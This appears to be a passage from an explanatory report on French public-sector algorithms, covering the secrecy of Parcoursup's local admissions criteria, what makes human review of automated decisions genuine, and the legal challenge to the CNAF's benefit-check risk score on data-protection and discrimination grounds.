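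Most of the controversy concerns the local step, where the committees choose their own criteria. Most institutions use a tool supplied by the ministry, which works from marks. Sciences Po Bordeaux built its own, which takes into account how far a pupil's marks stand above the class average and so works against schools that inflate grades. It also favours scholarship holders and pupils from schools in the *cordées de la réussite*, an outreach scheme. The two tools selected very different groups in 2023:

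| Share of candidates selected | Bordeaux's own tool | Ministry's tool |
|---|---|---|
| From schools in the outreach scheme | 19% | 3% |
| Scholarship holders | 12% | 5% |
| From overseas France | 8.5% | 3.5% |

The first two gaps are partly deliberate, because the tool favours those groups. But the figures show how much a candidate's chances can depend on settings most candidates never see.

The law keeps those settings largely secret. The Education Code exempts the local tools from the duties to give notice and publish the rules, in order to protect the teaching staff's deliberations. Rejected candidates can still ask which criteria the committee used and why it turned them down.

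The Défenseur objected early, in decisions 2018-323 and 2019-021. In the second, from January 2019, Jacques Toubon, then head of the institution, asked the ministry to publish how local committees assess applications, including how they use algorithms. He also warned that choosing between candidates by the school they came from could amount to discrimination.

The Conseil d'État did not adopt the Défenseur des droits' position on publication. The student union UNEF had asked the Université des Antilles for its local algorithm and source code, and a lower court ordered the university to hand them over. In June 2019 the Conseil d'État reversed that order, holding that only candidates could obtain this information, and only about their own applications.

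UNEF then challenged the law itself. In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents but accepted the restriction. Its reasons were that secrecy protects the independence of the teaching teams and the authority of their decisions, and that a committee may not rank candidates by algorithm alone and must assess their merits. However, it required each institution to publish the criteria it used, and the extent to which it used algorithms, once the admissions round is over. Candidates can therefore find out how the previous year's committee worked, but the information comes too late for those it rejected.

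At the March 2026 hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe said that the administration had refused to publish the algorithm of Parcoursup, the national platform. He added that a court had accepted the refusal because of the security risk, although the Cada had favoured publication. The ministry had already released the code of the matching step in 2018, so the dispute presumably concerned other parts of the platform. Pénicaud replied that the British government prefers to fix security flaws rather than withhold the code.

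Change came through political pressure, after pupils blockaded schools in autumn 2026 over timetables, class sizes and other grievances. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu asked his ministers for more transparency on Parcoursup while 400 to 500 schools were still blocked, according to Carbonnet's *Algorithmes « discriminatoires », système « opaque et hypocrite »* (2026). On 26 October the government promised to replace the platform in 2028. According to the Ministère de l'Education nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe* (2026), each course is to publish its criteria from the 2027 round, and candidates are to receive an explanation of every refusal. When talks on the new system began, pupils', students' and trade union organisations walked out of a meeting over the presence of far-right and employers' representatives, according to Journal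 du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026).

François-Noël Buffet, the current Défenseur, returned to the subject on 18 November in the institution's annual report on children's rights. In Recommendation 16, quoted in LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026), he asks the two education ministries to guarantee effective human intervention in school and university placement, publish the criteria of local algorithms, and stop taking the school of origin into account. Three weeks earlier, the government had promised to publish the criteria, but the other two requests go beyond that promise.

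A committee that marks down applicants from certain schools may put pupils from poorer areas at a disadvantage, and place of residence is itself a protected ground. But Bordeaux uses information about schools to help such pupils, so a strict ban on considering the school of origin might end its bonus for the outreach scheme, and perhaps its comparison with the class average.

### When is the human involvement real?

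The secrecy around Parcoursup is meant to protect committees' deliberations, but committees may not deliberate on every file. For law degrees alone, the University of Paris I received 14,777 applications in 2018. Committees have about a month to rank applications, so Paris I's would have had to review nearly 500 files a day, with no days off. A senator said in 2019 that the first automated ranking at Paris Descartes, which had 9,841 applications, eliminated a large share of candidates. If nobody looked at those candidates' files, there were no deliberations about them to protect, and the decisions would look solely automated.

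Hédon treated this as the central problem in 2024, because people's rights depend heavily on whether a decision is partly or solely automated. Her staff had found a clear example in Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to *lycées*. In 2021 it rejected all of one girl's choices. Her parents were surprised because her marks were good, so they asked for the data and found that the system had recorded her school assessments as zero. By law, an official takes these decisions with the help of a commission. Yet nobody had queried the zero, and the education authority could not show the Défenseur that the commission had done anything. Hédon concluded that the decision had been entirely automated.

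She suspected that the same was true of many other Affelnet decisions. Her inference is reasonable because a commission that examined files one by one would probably have noticed a score of zero, though a single file cannot prove it. The case also shows that the right to an explanation can help people find errors themselves, since the parents found this one by asking for the data before the Défenseur had investigated.

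Hédon says that an official who simply clicks "validate" has not intervened. The official needs the authority to depart from the result and the time and skill to check it. Maxwell adds that the official must understand the algorithm's limits and ask whether the case is unusual. Even a competent official may defer to the software, because people tend to trust a computed result or stick to the first answer they see. An official who overrules the software may also have to justify the decision to a superior, while one who follows it usually does not. An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that officials aren't really checking the results, since a simple and accurate program might be right almost every time.

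Hédon recommended binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. An administration would decide in advance when the official steps in, what they check, what they consider besides the algorithm's result, and how much time they have. It could then test whether the checks work, for instance by slipping in files with known errors. The Conseil d'État had suggested non-binding criteria of this kind in 2014, but they still did not exist ten years later.

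If the government does not adopt such criteria, Hédon suggested considering a test devised by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. Under this test, the law would treat a decision as solely automated if the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself. A ranked list of candidates would probably qualify, but a warning that a file needs a closer look would not. The test would be much easier to apply, because nobody would have to reconstruct what an official was thinking. But it would also cover decisions in which officials check every result carefully, so the ban on sensitive data would apply to those decisions too. Many social services process data about disability, so they might have to stop using algorithms that calculate what disabled people are owed. Hédon recognised this difficulty and called for clearer European guidelines on what counts as sensitive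 data and for a rethink of the ban itself.

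## The benefit-check score before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État to stop the CNAF, the national family allowances fund, from scoring benefit recipients to help decide whom to check. The Défenseur has submitted observations in the case, no. 498440, which raises questions about access to source code, the burden of proof and Article 22 of the GDPR. The claimants include the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and a lawyers' union. They had first asked the CNAF's director to abandon the score. The director did not reply, which under French law counted as a refusal on 16 September 2024, and the claimants are challenging that refusal. Ten more organisations, including the CGT trade union, joined the case in November 2025.

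### How the score works

Every month the CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores, one per household, from data on over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). It has used such a score since about 2010 and has rebuilt the model several times. The score estimates the risk that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. Inspectors at the local benefit offices (CAF) then work from a list of files ranked from highest score to lowest.

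These lists triggered 254,158 checks in 2021, covering about 1.9% of households, according to the claimants' brief (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, *Mémoire en observations*, January 2026). The CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports that the number had fallen to 166,000 by 2024. That was under 1% of all CAF checks, but most of the others were automatic comparisons with other agencies' records. The score accounted for 46% of on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

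The CNAF built the current model, in use since January 2026, from random checks on 12,000 files, about 18% of which contained an overpayment of the size it was looking for. Because the sample was random, the model was not simply trained on people inspectors had suspected in the past.

The model uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% risk corresponds to odds of 0.25. An odds ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds compared with a reference category, other things being equal.

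The CNAF uses one set of odds ratios for months before the CAF began pre-filling income declarations, which happened in March 2025 in most of the country, and another for the months since. In the model without pre-filled data, the ratio is 2.7 for in-work benefit above €250 a month, 1.5 for a child over 19, and 1.5 for average total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month. A household with a 20-year-old child, an average of €300 a month in in-work benefit and €800 a month in total benefits would therefore have about 6.1 times the odds (2.7 × 1.5 × 1.5) of a household with no child over 19, no in-work benefit and less than €200 a month in total benefits. If the second household had a 5% risk, the first would have a risk of about 24%, roughly five times as high.

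The household's real multiplier would probably be higher, at about 11.5. The same model applies a ratio of 1.9 to people whose quarterly income declarations include a yes or no answer about maintenance payments, and recipients of in-work benefit have to file these declarations.

The final score averages the two models' scores, weighted by the number of months each model covers in the past two years. In the model with pre-filled data, the three characteristics in the example multiply the odds by about 9.8. By December 2026 this model covers 21 of the 24 months in most of the country, and from March 2027 it will be the only one.

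### The route to the source code

Before the case began, La Quadrature du Net asked the CNAF for the source code, but the CNAF refused to release the version in use. In opinion 20226179 of 15 December 2022, the Cada accepted the refusal because disclosure could hinder the search for offences. The CNAF released only parts of older versions, which gave the claimants the variables and ratios of the 2010 and 2014 models. When they sued, the CAF were using a model built in 2018.

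The refusal fits poorly with the CNAF's explanation that these checks are meant to find mistakes in declarations, not fraud. But the claimants concede that the exception depends on the effects of disclosure, not on why the CNAF built the score. The Cada's concern had some basis, since score-triggered checks accounted for 26% of the fraud cases detected in 2024, even though only 7% of them ended in a finding of fraud.

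On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code of the new model, including every coefficient. Five days later it was still defending secrecy in court, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh. Publishing the new code makes the earlier refusal harder to defend, though older versions may have been easier to manipulate. At least one older version counted how often recipients logged in to the website or sent emails, which they could easily change, whereas the new model leaves out such behaviour. La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 model on 28 January and had received no answer when the claimants filed their last brief two days later.

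### Is the score itself a decision?

The claimants argue that the score is a solely automated decision under Article 22, like the credit score in *SCHUFA*. The CNAF replies that an inspector decides whether to open a check, and that inspectors do not see the scores directly. It gave the court a table showing that 37% of files scoring between 0.9 and 1, the top of the scale, went unchecked for the next 12 months.

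In *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' brief of December 2025, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh draws the opposite conclusion from the same table. The CAF checked 28% of files scoring 0.6 to 0.7, 54% of those scoring 0.7 to 0.8, 60% of those scoring 0.8 to 0.9, and 63% of those scoring above 0.9. But the table combines every local office and every type of check, so it cannot show how closely inspectors follow their own lists.

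The claimants quote minutes of a CNAF ethics committee meeting on 4 November 2025, according to which inspectors check nearly all files in the top 1% of scores because these come first on their lists. According to the minutes (CNAF, 2025), there is also a "real risk" that the score will count as an automated decision if it proves decisive, even though a person is involved.

*SCHUFA* seems to fit the files at the top of the list well. For files further down, inspectors also consider other information and plan visits to reduce travel, so the score may matter less. The Conseil d'État would have to decide whether Article 22 covers a system that largely determines the outcome for some households but not for others.

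The parties also disagree about whether a check affects people significantly. The CNAF argues that it merely requires them to answer an inspector's requests. Hédon rejected this in her observations because a check causes worry, intrudes on private life and can make people feel under suspicion. Inspectors may visit the home, examine documents and question neighbours. A study that the CNAF commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois and colleagues found that inspectors tended to treat a file's selection as a sign of fraud and to conduct their inquiries accordingly.

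If Article 22 applies, the CNAF needs the French exception for administrative decisions. The claimants say a score is not such a decision, because nobody signs it or sends it to the recipient. They regard it as a decision in EU law but only a preparatory step in French law, which would leave it outside the exception. The CNAF replies that only an administrative act can be a decision under the GDPR. That reply looks weak, because the EU Court gives "decision" its own, broad meaning. The CNAF has a better argument in saying that inspectors exercise a real choice.

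### Proving discrimination without the current code

The CNAF also argues that the burden of proof does not shift when associations sue without representing an identified victim. The 2008 law gives this argument some support, since it refers to a person who considers themselves a victim. The claimants rely on *Feryn* (2008), in which the EU Court shifted the burden in a case brought by a Belgian equality body without an identified victim. They say a court must distinguish between who may sue and who must prove what.

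The 1978 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in social security contains no rule on proof, which is a further difficulty. The claimants consider the shift in the burden of proof a general principle that applies anyway. If the Conseil d'État has doubts, they want it to ask the EU Court whether the shift covers social security cases and whether associations without identified victims can rely on it.

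Hédon supported the claimants on proof in decision 2025-177 of 3 October 2025, which contains her observations to the court. This account of her reasoning relies solely on the claimants' briefs, which may leave out passages that help the CNAF. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, she considered their evidence sufficient to presume indirect discrimination. She also wrote that the court could not require them to produce the exact model in use, because they had no access to it. The EU Court reasoned similarly in *Danfoss*.

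The claimants also asked the Conseil d'État to order the CNAF to produce the 2018 code and its odds ratios. Under case law going back to *Barel* (1954), the court can treat a claimant's allegations as established if an administration does not respond to such an order. The quoted passages do not show whether Hédon used her own power to demand the code.

### Who gets checked

The claimants' best evidence comes from the CNAF's own statisticians. In October 2025 they gave the ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit, a study of the households with the highest 5% of scores. The claimants report these figures for the 2018 model:

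| Type of household | Share of all recipient households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-triggered checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Single father | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Receives minimum income benefit (RSA) | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both foreign nationals | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

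Single mothers' share of checks was about three times their share of recipient households. Single fathers were also over-represented, so the score seems to depend on single parenthood rather than sex. That may still be indirect sex discrimination, because women head about 93% of single-parent households that receive benefits.

The nationality figures should be read with more caution. The brief puts one-adult foreign households at 8% of recipients but single people from outside the EU at 10.6%, which is impossible if both percentages describe the same population. The court would need the study itself to resolve the discrepancy, but foreigners are clearly over-represented in both sets of figures.

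The CNAF disputes that its own study is reliable or significant. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that the study covers all recipients in 2024, so it has no sampling problem. The CNAF also argues that any selection method puts more pressure on some groups. But a random draw would check each group roughly in proportion to its size. Single mothers would face far fewer checks than they do now, though households with no income would face more because the score tends not to flag them.

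### Can the CNAF justify the difference?

The CNAF justifies the score by saying that it wants to find overpayments and pay people the right amount, but doesn't have enough staff to check everyone thoroughly. It considers the score appropriate because the data are representative and the statistical method is easy to explain. The score reflects real differences in risk. In the random sample, 42% of households receiving more than €250 a month of in-work benefit had an overpayment of the targeted size, compared with 11% of those without the benefit.

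Those differences do not prove that the score is necessary. The claimants suggest random checks, or having people identify patterns of serious fraud. They also say that poorer recipients make more mistakes because the state has made their benefits complicated, and that the state cannot use this complexity to justify checking them more.

Hédon accepted that managing public money properly and fighting fraud are legitimate aims. But she concluded that the CNAF had not provided enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve them. It had therefore failed to disprove indirect discrimination. The claimants' lawyer writes that Hédon found no legitimate aim, which contradicts her words quoted earlier in the same brief.

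Under her conclusion, the CNAF could still defend the score with better evidence. It plans to compare the new model's results with a random draw and with a simple selection of the households that receive the most money. This could show how many overpayments the CNAF would miss by using a fairer method. Testing a version of the score designed to reduce the gaps between groups would be even more useful.

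The passages quoted from Hédon's observations propose no remedy. The claimants want the court to annul the director's refusal and order the CNAF to abandon the score.

The CNAF removed the recipient's sex, nationality, address and history of checks from the new model. It had been willing to keep disability benefits as a variable, but they did not pass its statistical selection. According to the claimants, the October 2025 study still found almost all the same groups over-represented under the new model. They have also asked the court, if it rejects their main arguments, to end the system from 1 January 2026, when the new model came into use.

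### Family and income as variables

The claimants also allege direct discrimination. They point to variables that raise the score for households that have a child over 19, include a partner who does not work, or receive minimum income benefit. They argue that using these variables means treating people less favourably because of their family situation or economic vulnerability.

The CNAF replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use but object to using the same information to select people for checks. The distinction is sound, but it does not make the use of every variable unlawful. For example, a parent loses benefits if an adult child earns more than 55% of the minimum wage, so the CNAF could argue that households with and without such a child are not in comparable situations.

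The CNAF can less easily deny that it uses people's economic situation, because it acknowledges in its published note that several variables reflect that situation. It calls this unavoidable, since many benefits depend on income, and interprets the 2008 law as allowing such criteria if they are a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate aim. If the court agrees, the direct discrimination claim on this ground will depend on much the same evidence as the indirect one.

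Some of the claimants' examples are weaker. They present the maintenance variable as discrimination by family situation, but the ratio is 1.9 whether or not someone receives maintenance, so the variable seems to pick out people who file quarterly declarations rather than separated parents. They also argue that the 2014 model discriminated directly against women because it raised the score after a separation, divorce or bereavement. Indirect discrimination fits better, because the same variable also raised men's scores.

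### Fraud or honest mistakes?

The proportionality claim concerns privacy. The claimants say the CNAF processes intimate details about millions of people to find overpayments, which is a less important aim than fighting fraud. The Conseil constitutionnel has recognised the fight against benefit fraud as an objective of constitutional value, but fraud requires intent, and the model cannot detect intent. The CNAF answers that the system serves to fight fraud, that the CNIL authorised it for this purpose in 2010, and that its variables relate directly to this aim.

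The old authorisation does not establish that the processing is lawful, because the GDPR has since made the CNAF itself responsible for showing this. The claimants' complaint about irrelevant data was strongest against older versions of the model that counted emails and website visits. The new model has 17 variables for the earlier period and 11 for the later one, nearly all concerning benefits, income or household circumstances. The claimants can still object that the CNAF scores every household each month to check a small fraction of them.

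Hédon returned to targeting in April 2026 in the Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). The report criticises excessive checks on some groups, the "approximate" justification for unequal treatment by targeting algorithms, and the poor evaluation of their effects on the people selected. It accepts that agencies may carry out checks, but calls for strong procedural safeguards, tools whose effects are proportionate to the financial risk, and a clear distinction between fraud and honest mistakes. It cites an estimate that people insured by social security account for about 36% of social fraud, compared with 52% for businesses and the self-employed. Fear of checks may discourage people from claiming what they are owed, and an estimated 34% of those entitled to minimum income benefit do not claim it.

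The written phase of the case was due to close at the end of January 2026. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring and called for a referral to the EU Court, whose answer would apply across Europe. No ruling or referral was publicly known by early December 2026. The CNAF expects pre-filled declarations to make many other checks unnecessary. It plans to move some of the freed staff to checks triggered by the score, so more households may face these checks.
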